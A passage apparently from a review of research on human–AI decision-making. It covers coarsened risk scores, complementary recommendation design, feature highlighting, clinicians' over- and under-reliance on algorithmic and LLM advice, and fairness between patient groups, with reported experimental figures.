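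Human and AI assessments overlapped little in the fact-checking experiment, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.20. The overlap is far greater when a radiologist and an algorithm read the same X-ray. A hospital could therefore use the curve to shortlist displays, but it would have to test the chosen one on its own clinicians.

Showing exact scores can remain the best choice even where the assumption fails. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this requires only that people do better, on average, when they learn which score applies than when they know only the mixture. Nothing in their data contradicts this weaker condition.

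### Fewer categories with chosen cutoffs

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing an algorithm's exact score with a few categories and choosing the cutoffs to correct for the way people misuse the score.

Suppose the treatment threshold is 1/2, and the algorithm gives 100 patients a score of 60% and another 100 a score of 90%. A clinician who underweights algorithms treats only when the score is above 70%. If the display shows the exact scores, the clinician treats the 90% group, for a payoff of 80, and wrongly leaves the 60% group untreated. If it shows only "above 50%" for all 200 patients, the clinician knows that their average probability is 75%. Because this is above 70%, the clinician treats them all, and the payoff rises to 100.

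The cutoff has to be right. If the display read "above 30%" and the group also contained 100 patients with a score of 40%, the average would fall to 63%, so the clinician would treat nobody and the payoff would be 0.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the decision-maker's private information, telling the decision-maker only whether the score is above a single well-chosen cutoff always leads to better decisions than showing the exact score, provided the decision-maker departs from Bayes' rule in any of the usual ways. The designer rarely knows that information. Without it, the best single cutoff is approximately the treatment threshold, the score at which someone with only the algorithm's information would switch actions. This threshold is 50% when the stakes are equal, and it would be 10% for the ovarian tumour model discussed earlier.

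The approximation requires that small changes in the cutoff hardly affect who follows the message, and that the people who follow it have private information much like everyone else's. The proof doesn't establish that a single cutoff beats the exact score when private information is unknown, because coarsening the score helps in some cases and hurts in others.

To find out which effect is larger, Dreyfuss and Hoong ran a trial in late 2024 with 149 US loan specialists, who had 12 years of experience on average. The specialists decided on real past applications to the lender Home Credit, and the researchers knew whether each borrower had repaid on time. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct one.

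| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The 50% cutoff therefore closed about a third of the accuracy gap between showing the exact score and always following the AI. It also saved about three seconds per application. Its advantage over the exact score was 4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7, so the true gain could be much smaller. The other two cutoffs were no better than the exact score, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the result.

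The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, and when they overrode it for their own reasons, they tended to make things worse, so a message that led them to follow it more often was likely to help. In the fact-checking experiment, people could find evidence the AI didn't have, and coarse levels were no better than exact scores. The difference in available information may explain the conflicting results, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and displays.

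A clinician with private information has more to lose from coarse categories. If an independent finding halves the odds, the clinician should still treat a patient with a score of 90% but not one with a score of 60%. The clinician can't tell these patients apart if the algorithm reports only "above 50%" for both.

Cutoffs could also vary from person to person. A statistical model of the specialists' past decisions predicted that giving each specialist their own best cutoff would add another 2.5 percentage points and change the cutoff for about 45% of them. In the fact-checking data, however, tailoring the design to individuals was expected to bring little improvement.

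### Recommendations designed around people's responses

Most recommendation systems advise the action that would be best if everyone followed the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, instead base the design on how a person would respond to each possible message, which can be "treat", "do not treat" or no recommendation.

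If a recommendation never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, then in each case the decision-maker either follows whatever recommendation they get or does what they would have done without it. When an algorithm advises a clinician based on a scan, recommending treatment therefore changes the outcome only for patients the clinician would treat if advised to but would otherwise leave untreated. The designer should ask whether those patients would benefit on average, because the average benefit for everyone with the same scan can lead to the wrong recommendation.

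In their experiment, 1,083 online participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. The participant knew the job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had access to the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Every participant could see a chart of how job and type together determined who was a good worker. All engineering applicants were good workers, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. The best rule based on the job alone, or on the type alone, was right 76% of the time.

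The standard algorithm recommended hiring every type of applicant except A. Hiring is the better choice for type E as a whole, because three of its five applicants are good. But two of those three are engineers, whom participants would hire without advice, and only one of the other three type-E applicants is good. A "complementary" algorithm therefore recommended against type E and left participants to overrule it for the engineers.

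| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Recommendations overruled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recommendations | 69.5% | – |
| Standard | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage: no recommendation for types B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary, with no recommendation for types B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Changing one recommendation raised accuracy by more than five percentage points, even though participants overruled the algorithm more often. A hospital that judged its system by how often clinicians agree with it would have chosen the worse design. However, someone who followed every recommendation would judge only 18 of the 25 applicants correctly with the complementary algorithm, compared with 19 with the standard one. The complementary design suits clinicians who reliably recognise the obvious cases, but it could harm patients if tired or inexperienced clinicians stopped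 checking its recommendations.

A perfectly rational person would have done best with the last design in the table, making only one mistake in 25. But participants did no better with it than with the simpler complementary design. When they got no recommendation, they often decided inconsistently.

### Learning how people respond

The researchers could design these rules because they knew what participants knew. A hospital usually doesn't know what its clinicians notice, but it may have records of decisions they made without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess show how to learn from the mistakes in such records. If clinicians leave some patients with a certain scan untreated, and most of those patients would have benefited, the algorithm should recommend treatment for patients with that scan. If clinicians don't often enough withhold treatment that would help or give treatment that wouldn't, it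 should recommend nothing.

What counts as common enough depends on when people comply with advice. The method yields the triage rule if clinicians are as likely to give up a correct decision as a wrong one, and the complementary rule if they are much more likely to give up a wrong one. Records of unassisted decisions can't be used to tell which is true, because they contain no responses to advice. They may also lack the outcomes needed to identify mistakes, for example when clinicians decided against a biopsy.

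The hospital could instead assign several recommendation rules at random and compare the results. The researchers tried this with their own data. For each personality type, they took the recommendation from the group of participants that had done best on that type. Together, these recommendations were the same as the triage rule, which had been right 78.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the complementary rule.

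Combining the best parts of different rules can produce a worse rule because people interpret each recommendation in light of the whole rule. "Hire" means something different from an algorithm that recommends hiring four types out of five than from one that recommends hiring only two. The method assumes that people's response to a recommendation doesn't depend on the rest of the rule. If that had been true, the combined rule should have been at least as good as any of the originals, apart from chance. A hospital that builds a rule from separate parts should test the whole rule before adopting it.

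### Choosing which facts to highlight

An algorithm can also help by picking out the parts of a long record that deserve attention, without giving a score or a recommendation. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that has access to every feature of a case but can show the decision-maker only a limited number of them.

The best choice of what to show depends on how people interpret that choice. Suppose a patient has had two tests, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the screen has room for one result. The algorithm shows the first result if the two agree and the second if they differ. A reader who knows this rule can work out both results from the one shown. For example, if the screen shows a positive first result, the second must be positive too. Guo and Spiess call such a reader sophisticated. A naive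 reader still thinks the hidden result is equally likely to be positive or negative.

Codes like this are fragile. The researchers also prove that finding the best one is computationally intractable in general, even when the algorithm may show only one feature. For naive readers, a computer can find the best selection in reasonable time if few features are shown. The researchers recommend designing for naive readers, because a rule that is ideal for sophisticated readers can badly mislead everyone else.

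A simple rule for naive readers is to show whatever is most surprising. Suppose a record covers a very large number of possible findings, each independently present in 10% of patients, and the screen has room for 5% of them. If the screen shows the same findings for every patient, the reader's average squared error per finding is 0.086. If it shows findings that are present in the patient, the error falls to 0.050 for a naive reader and 0.045 for a sophisticated reader, who also learns from what is missing.

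When findings are related, the surprise rule can waste space on several facts that imply one another. A better method adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that most improves the reader's understanding of the case given what is already shown. Guo and Spiess simulated this with survey data on 1,521 homes near Minneapolis, each with 43 features besides its market value. The simulated reader had to estimate the market value and the features not shown. Errors are scaled so that a reader who sees no features has an error of 1.

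| Features shown | Error |
| --- | --- |
| The same 10 for every home | 0.385 |
| 10 chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 |
| As many as help for each home (typically 25) | 0.132 |

Choosing features for each home more than halved the error compared with a fixed list. The improvement over showing everything is less relevant to a hospital, because the algorithm was given each home's market value and could leave out true facts that would have pulled the reader's estimate away from that value. An algorithm advising on treatment doesn't have the correct answer, so if its prediction were wrong, the same method would select the facts that made that prediction most convincing. The simulation involved no people, so it also doesn't show whether clinicians read highlighted facts naively.

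### Is withholding information manipulation?

All these designs withhold information from clinicians to change what they do. One could object that this treats clinicians as parts of a system to adjust, rather than as professionals who must answer for their decisions.

Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that coarsening changes the information "without deception". Every message is true, the designer announces the cutoff in advance, and the human makes the final decision. The loan specialists could look up the cutoff and the AI's error rates at any time. When the researchers let them choose, 69 of the 149 preferred the exact probability, 45 preferred a yes-or-no message, and 35 preferred no AI. Many risk tools already coarsen their output into colours or a scale of one to six, often with arbitrary cutoffs.

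Agarwal and colleagues also allow only calibrated messages in their main designs. A designer could offset people's tendency to underweight the AI by exaggerating its scores, for example by displaying 95% when the true figure is 85%. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may wear off once people learn the numbers are inflated.

An advantage of highlighting is that clinicians can check each fact against the record. But Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other aims could mislead people by leaving out the most relevant facts.

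The objection partly stands even when the advice is truthful and the rule is public. The hospital that got 60% of its patients treated announced its rule, and clinicians understood its recommendations correctly. Patients still lost everything they could have gained from honest advice. That hospital differs from a well-meaning one in its aim, which clinicians can't see on the screen. They could judge that aim better if the hospital published why it chose its cutoff and how the choice affects patients.

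Coarsening also withholds useful detail from clinicians who would have used the exact score well, such as the surgeon in the ovarian tumour example, whose own threshold was below the label's cutoff. A hospital could reduce this loss by showing the category first and the exact score on request, but none of these experiments tested this.

A decision-maker's bias does not automatically justify withholding information. The fact-checkers put too much weight on their own judgement, and they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its score was 50%. Showing exact scores still worked best for the decisions left to them, because the extra information helped more than the reduced effort hurt. The opposite may be true in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people did better with a less precise AI because they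 tried harder. A hospital that wants to hide a score therefore needs evidence that its own clinicians make better decisions without it.

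## How clinicians respond to algorithmic advice

Whether a clinician makes a mistake by overriding an algorithm's advice depends on what the clinician knew at the time. To judge this, researchers have to compare the clinician's choice with the best choice someone could have made with the same information.

### Telling rational distrust from error

Guo and colleagues base this comparison on the clinician's judgement before seeing the advice, the algorithm's recommendation, and the features of the case. They measure reliance only where the recommendation differs from the clinician's initial judgement, because when the two match, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the algorithm.

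Suppose a clinician and an algorithm disagree about whether to treat each of 100 patients, so exactly one of the two is right in each case. Sixty of the patients have ordinary scans, and the algorithm is right for 80% of them. The other 40 have a metal implant that makes the algorithm less accurate, and the clinician is right for 75% of them.

| How the clinician settles the 100 disagreements | Times they follow the algorithm | Correct decisions |
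| --- | --- | --- |
| Always keeps their own judgement | 0 | 42 |
| Always follows the algorithm | 100 | 58 |
| Follows it except for patients with an implant | 60 | 78 |
| Follows it for 60 patients, ignoring who has an implant | 60 | 52 |
| Follows it for everyone without an implant and half of those with one | 80 | 68 |

Guo and colleagues call the better of the two fixed policies the rational baseline, which is 58 here. The rational benchmark, 78, is the best result anyone could get by choosing case by case. Even a clinician who reaches the benchmark accepts 12 wrong recommendations and overrides 10 right ones, which the usual definitions would count as 22 errors of reliance.

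The clinician in the fourth row follows the algorithm exactly as often as they should, but for the wrong patients. Guo and colleagues call the resulting shortfall discrimination loss. The clinician in the last row follows the algorithm too often and so makes ten fewer correct decisions, which is reliance loss. Learning the algorithm's overall accuracy may correct how often a clinician follows it, but the clinician needs to know about the implants to choose the right patients.

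Guo and colleagues re-analysed three earlier experiments, none of them clinical, and interpreted the results differently by separating how often people followed advice from whether they followed it in the right cases. In one experiment, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

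The benchmark includes only the private information that the clinician's first judgement reveals. A judgement of "treat" doesn't show whether the clinician was nearly certain or barely convinced. If clinicians override the algorithm mainly when they are nearly certain, good overrides may be counted as mistakes when the benchmark is calculated from these judgements alone. Recording the clinician's probability estimate before they see the advice would reduce this problem.

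In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the same approach to measure what each side could add to the other. Their measure is like the marginal value described earlier, but it uses each side's decisions as a stand-in for its information.

One study compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays from a large hospital database. It used two blood tests, for substances that rise when the heart is strained or damaged, as the ground truth. Every model contained useful information that the reports lacked, and vice versa, so a rational decision-maker would have done better with both than with either alone. This result does not show whether real radiologists can achieve that improvement.

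### Radiologists and an algorithm's probabilities

The earlier example of the opacity and the missing cough came from an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, which first appeared in 2023. Radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, with and without an algorithm's probabilities. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the algorithm's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

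Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the algorithm's predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, an error economists call automation neglect. They also treated the predictions and their readings as independent, although both came partly from the same image.

Ignoring the overlap between an algorithm's evidence and one's own and giving the algorithm too little weight are mistakes that can cancel out. Suppose the algorithm's evidence multiplies the odds of disease by 4, but the radiologist has already noticed part of it, so the correct multiplier is 2. A radiologist who ignores the overlap multiplies by 4. If they also give the algorithm only half its proper weight, they multiply by √4 = 2 and are right by accident. When the algorithm has detected something entirely new, the same radiologist would still multiply by 2, although the correct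 multiplier is 4. An average effect near zero can therefore hide large errors on individual patients.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the algorithm, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the algorithm.

Later work has supported the finding of automation neglect but has not shown that it holds in general. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also found it in a new experiment on AI recommendations. When the adviser is a language model that gives its reasons in words, some people instead give the advice too much weight.

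### Language models as diagnostic advisers

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing in an answer instead of choosing from a list. A control group worked without AI. The others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

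| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group, in percentage points (95% interval) | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

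The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4. In every format, radiologists followed correct diagnoses more often than wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They were worst at this with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

The step-by-step argument had the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues believe it helped radiologists check the model's reasoning. Two findings make this explanation less certain. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the argument for it was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%), which is surprising if they were checking the steps. The advice in this format was also more accurate. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, the step-by-step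 argument had no significant advantage, although this also removed the cases where the format could make the most difference.

GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. For every 100 cases with a step-by-step argument, GPT-4 was right in 80 and wrong in 20. The radiologists rejected about 14 of the wrong diagnoses, but also between five and seven of the right ones. When there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but in open-ended diagnosis the doctor still has to find the right answer. Because the group was less accurate than GPT-4, the radiologists must have gained fewer correct diagnoses by rejecting wrong ones than they lost by rejecting right ones.

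"Followed" here means the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's. Spitzer and colleagues didn't record what each radiologist would have answered without advice, so some matches with the model's wrong diagnoses may be mistakes the radiologist would have made anyway. For the same reason, the results can't be split into reliance loss and discrimination loss.

Another kind of study asks physicians which system's advice they would adopt. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians ranked three answers to each of 315 cases with images, without knowing which system had written each answer. The cases came mostly from medical examinations and textbooks. One answer came from an agentic AI, meaning one that chooses and uses tools. This was OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search and clinical calculators. The other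 two came from o3 without tools and the older GPT-4o.

Yan and colleagues counted over-reliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first, and aversion when a physician did not rank a right answer first. For o3 with tools, over-reliance occurred with 23.9% of wrong answers and aversion with 4.6% of right ones. For o3 without tools, over-reliance was 27.4% and aversion was 52.9%.

These rates come from rankings, so they don't measure how often physicians would follow the systems. Physicians had to rank some answer first even when all three were wrong, and this counted as over-reliance. When two systems were both right, physicians had to rank one of them second or third, and this counted as aversion. The 52.9% may therefore mainly reflect a preference for the other version of the same model.

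The physicians could distinguish good answers from bad ones. They ranked o3 with tools first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right and in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong. But they preferred its reasoning to that of the version without tools in 84% of cases, although its answer was right in only 35%. The most common reason was that it had cited medical literature or guidelines. The study is weak evidence about clinicians in general, because it involved three physicians and a model from 2025, but it illustrates how physicians can favor a model's reasoning more often than its answer is right.

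### When explanations help and when they mislead

Guo and colleagues point out in their work on reliance that, in theory, an explanation calculated from the image and the algorithm's prediction can't help a rational decision-maker who already has both. But people overlook things, so an explanation can help by drawing their attention to a real sign of disease. It can also make a wrong recommendation look better supported than it is.

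Xu, Hu and colleagues measured both effects in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), the preprint of an experiment that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The figures here come from the preprint, and the main ones match those given for the published version in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). In the first part of the experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether moles in 12 photographs were melanoma or harmless, with advice from an AI that was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

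Advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Adding the written explanation made both effects larger, with a rise of 13.4 points and a fall of 21.1 points.

*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a similar trade-off among 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student assessed 15 real cases with advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. The students stated the probability of each diagnosis before and after seeing the advice, and the payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. They also predicted how much they would learn from the advice. Half the advice formats included an explanation.

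The two experiments allow a rough calculation of when an explanation is worth adding to a bare recommendation:

| | Members of the public | Medical students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the explanation when the AI is right | +4.8 points | +4.3 points |
| Effect when the AI is wrong | −6.5 points | −4.6 points |
| Accuracy of the AI | 83.3% | 73.4% |
| Average effect | +2.9 points | +1.9 points |
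| AI accuracy at which the average effect is zero | 58% | 52% |

Khanna and colleagues report an average effect of 3.2 points for the students, but this matches the gain from the correct cases alone. Subtracting the loss from the wrong cases leaves 1.9 points.

On average, then, the explanations helped both groups. The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. If the mistakes the explanations caused were more than about 2.6 times as harmful as the ones they prevented, the students' patients would have been better off without the explanations. The calculation also assumes that people would respond the same way to an AI with a different accuracy.

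The students' probabilities show that they trusted the AI too much when its advice came with an explanation, which is why explanations did harm. They responded as if the AI were 88% accurate in cases where it was right and 79% accurate where it was wrong, both above its true accuracy of 73.4%. The difference between the two figures suggests that students could partly tell good advice from bad. They also underestimated in advance how much explanations would persuade them.

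Khanna and colleagues emphasise the danger to students who were unsure of the diagnosis beforehand. Advice with an explanation lowered these students' accuracy by 14.4 points when it was wrong and raised it by 13.8 points when it was right, which was much more often. At the AI's actual accuracy, the average effect on them is a gain of about 6 points, larger than for other students, although wrong advice also harmed them most.

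The researchers propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, or only to less skilled users, and estimate that this would be worth 25–40% more than always showing them. The break-even point of 52% supports a modest version, in which the system omits explanations for its least certain diagnoses. But once users notice the pattern, an explanation will itself signal that the AI is confident, and the effects measured in the experiment may change.

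### Whether doctors resist wrong advice

In the second part of the skin experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. The lead author says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while other people use the explanation to form an opinion.

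The task may explain part of this resistance. Without advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence of resistance, because the students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

The physicians' larger problem was relying too little on the AI, which was right in about 79% of cases. Its advice raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by about 21 points, but only to 33%. With advice, at least one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases, up from 16%, so they often listed the right diagnosis but didn't rank it first. Physicians who knew the AI's accuracy and had only the image to go on should have put its diagnosis first far more often.

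The same is true of the members of the public. They were right about 75.8% of the images, but would have been right about 83.3% if they had followed the AI every time. They looked too trusting when the AI was wrong, but over all 12 images they trusted it too little. A study that reports only how often people accept wrong advice would not show this.

The physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points when the prediction came with a written explanation and by 25.8 points when it came alone, although the difference could be due to chance. With the explanation, however, their confidence matched their accuracy better, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

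Other explanations have improved doctors' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues found that explanations resembling a dermatologist's own reasoning raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the AI's prediction alone. In the study's 2024 preprint, which compared 76 dermatologists with and without the explanations, the gain was unrelated to their experience. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) used a simulated clinical task and found that text explanations led to severe over-reliance but could help when combined with images that highlighted the relevant areas. Explanations were most useful when good ones came with right advice and bad ones with wrong advice. This fits the theory, since an explanation helps people decide when to follow advice only if its quality varies with whether the advice is right.

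### Skill, order and the source of the advice

A rational decision-maker with weaker evidence of their own should follow an adviser more often, and people do behave this way. In the skin experiment, Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among the public, deferential participants had been right 65.8% of the time without advice, compared with 72.5% for the others. Without advice, deferential physicians had also done worse than their colleagues.

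Xu and colleagues see this as a danger, because the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. But deferring was often the right policy. If someone who is right 66% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 83% of the time, and their errors are independent, the odds that the AI is right are (83/17) ÷ (66/34), or about 2.5 to 1. Even someone who is right 72.5% of the time should side with the AI, unless they have a particular reason to be sure about the image.

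The theory also predicts that advice will help more when it contains information the person lacks. Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 421 members of the public, who estimated house prices first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. The first model used two features that participants could see but not interpret. The second was equally accurate but did not use those features. The first model reduced participants' errors by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0. The difference grew to 6.9 against 5.3 when the display highlighted the features that gave the AI information participants lacked, so people made better use of the extra information when they could see where it came from.

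Other results don't fit the model of a rational decision-maker, who would update by Bayes' rule and reach the same posterior whether they saw the image or the advice first. In the skin experiment, showing the AI's advice first tended to make people more deferential. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

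Spitzer and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to earlier research on diagnostic software, which found that suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but hardly helped once doctors had formed a hypothesis. The two findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is better than the doctor's own first impression and hurts when it is worse. In the skin experiment, the timing of the advice made no significant difference to final accuracy.

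The label on advice can also affect how people respond to it, even when it shouldn't. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked participants to look for fractures on X-rays, with advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human. The humans were described as lay people in the first experiment and as expert radiologists in the second. Participants took longer to respond to the algorithm's advice in both experiments.

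To find out why people responded more slowly to an algorithm's advice, van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary, then decides. A slow response could mean that the person gathers evidence more slowly, starts out leaning towards one answer, or sets the boundary further away. Only the boundary differed, so participants wanted more evidence before responding to an algorithm but did not treat its advice as less reliable. The summary of the experiments doesn't identify the participants as clinicians. The finding still matters for interpreting clinicians' reluctance, because a clinician who takes longer to accept an algorithm's advice may follow it just as often.

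Clinicians may also give past errors too much weight. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reviews earlier research which found that trust in automated systems drops quickly after an error and is hard to restore, even when the system then performs well. A rational clinician would also lower their estimate of the system's accuracy after an error, but would raise it again as the system gave more correct advice.

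### Following and overriding in live care

In all these experiments, participants judged prepared cases with known answers, and no patient's care depended on the result. They usually lacked a full medical history and could not examine the patient. In hospitals, decisions affect real patients, but researchers often don't know which decisions were right.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged an embolism and 97% of the time when it did not.

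The theory predicts this difference for an uncommon condition, even if radiologists don't dislike alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of scans show an embolism, and that the AI flags 90% of those scans and 2% of the scans without one. The probability of an embolism is then 83% after a flag and 1% without a flag. A radiologist who never made a mistake would reject one flag in six but would rarely disagree with the AI about an unflagged scan.

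Radiologists also came to agree with the AI more often, rejecting 30% of its flags at first but only 12% by the second year. Whether this was an improvement depends on how many flags were correct, which agreement rates don't measure. If 88% were correct throughout, radiologists began by rejecting many real embolisms and learned to trust a good system. If only 70% were correct, their original rejection rate was about right and they have since begun to accept false alarms. The AI or the mix of patients may also have changed.

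Radiologists varied widely around this average. Some rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override the AI. Private information could justify some of this variation, but radiologists who read similar scans in the same hospital system are unlikely to have such different information about them. Some are probably relying on the AI too much or too little, though it's impossible to tell which radiologists are doing so from agreement rates alone.

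Patients' reactions may also influence whether clinicians follow algorithmic advice. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay reports an experiment in which 1,606 US adults imagined having a scan for lung cancer. When the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, participants' agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.0 on a six-point scale. It averaged about 4.6 when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, when the two agreed, and when there was no AI. A radiologist who cares about patients' confidence therefore has a reason to accept an alarm they consider false, as does one who fears liability. Nobody has measured how much this affects radiologists' decisions.

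During the rollout, the number of scans rose by 16% and the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while diagnostic speed stayed stable and patient mortality did not change. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI improved the workflow without harming patients. But mortality is a poor measure of whether radiologists rely on the AI appropriately, because they dispute its flags on only a small share of scans, and many patients would survive a wrong decision about one. A hospital could learn more by having specialists re-read a random sample of scans, including flags that radiologists accepted, flags they rejected and scans the AI had cleared. If radiologists also recorded their own reading of some of those scans before seeing the AI's, the hospital could calculate whether they follow the AI too often, too rarely, or for the wrong patients.

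## Fairness between patient groups

An algorithm can have the same error rates in two groups of patients and still help only one of them. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.8 and its false-positive rate is 0.25 in both groups, but the base rate is 0.4 in Group A and 0.2 in Group B. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, clinicians without advice treat nobody in either group.

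| | Group A | Group B | Group B with a stricter cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Posterior after "treat" | 68% | 44% | 60% |
| Best response | Follow | Ignore | Follow |
| Gain per patient | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Share of patients needing treatment who get it | 80% | 0% | 60% |

The algorithm has the same error rates in both groups, so it passes a common test of fairness. But the test measures the algorithm's recommendations, while patients are affected by the decisions that follow. A recommendation to treat is strong enough to act on in Group A but not in Group B, so 80% of the patients who need treatment receive it in Group A and none do in Group B.

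The clinicians are right to rely on the algorithm less for Group B. If they used the average base rate of 0.3 for both groups, the posterior after "treat" would be 58%. They would then follow the advice for everyone, and Group B would lose 0.04 per patient. Making clinicians follow the advice equally often for both groups would therefore harm Group B, the group it was meant to help.

The stricter cut-off makes the advice worth following in Group B, but the error rates now differ between the groups. The hospital could make them equal again by using the stricter cut-off for Group A too. With these numbers, that would raise Group A's gain slightly, from 0.17 to 0.18. If Group A's base rate were 0.5, however, the same change would lower its gain from 0.275 to 0.25 without benefiting Group B.

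### When the score measures the wrong thing

Comparing error rates also requires knowing what counts as an error. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Obermeyer and co-authors of a widely used tool for predicting patients' health risks. The tool gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients, which diverted resources from Black patients with greater needs. It used health care costs as a stand-in for need, and the health system spends less on Black patients even when their health is worse.

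Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of need leads to $1,000 of spending on a white patient and $800 on a Black patient. If a tool predicts costs perfectly for both groups, and a hospital offers extra care to patients with predicted costs above $10,000, white patients qualify above 10 units of need and Black patients only above 12.5. Comparing predicted with actual costs would not reveal this bias. Designing the tool to predict clinical need instead can reduce it, according to Sagona and colleagues.

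### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Even when an algorithm predicts the right thing, its inputs may suit one group better than another. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, work out which combinations of fairness and accuracy a given set of inputs allows. They measure each group's error as the average loss from wrong decisions about its members. One algorithm is more accurate than another if both groups' errors are lower, and fairer if the difference between those errors is smaller.

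The fairness-accuracy frontier contains every pair of errors, one for each patient group, that nobody could make both fairer and more accurate. Which pair a hospital should choose depends on its values. A utilitarian hospital minimises the total error, a Rawlsian one (after the philosopher John Rawls) minimises the error of the worse-off group, and an egalitarian one minimises the gap between the groups' errors.

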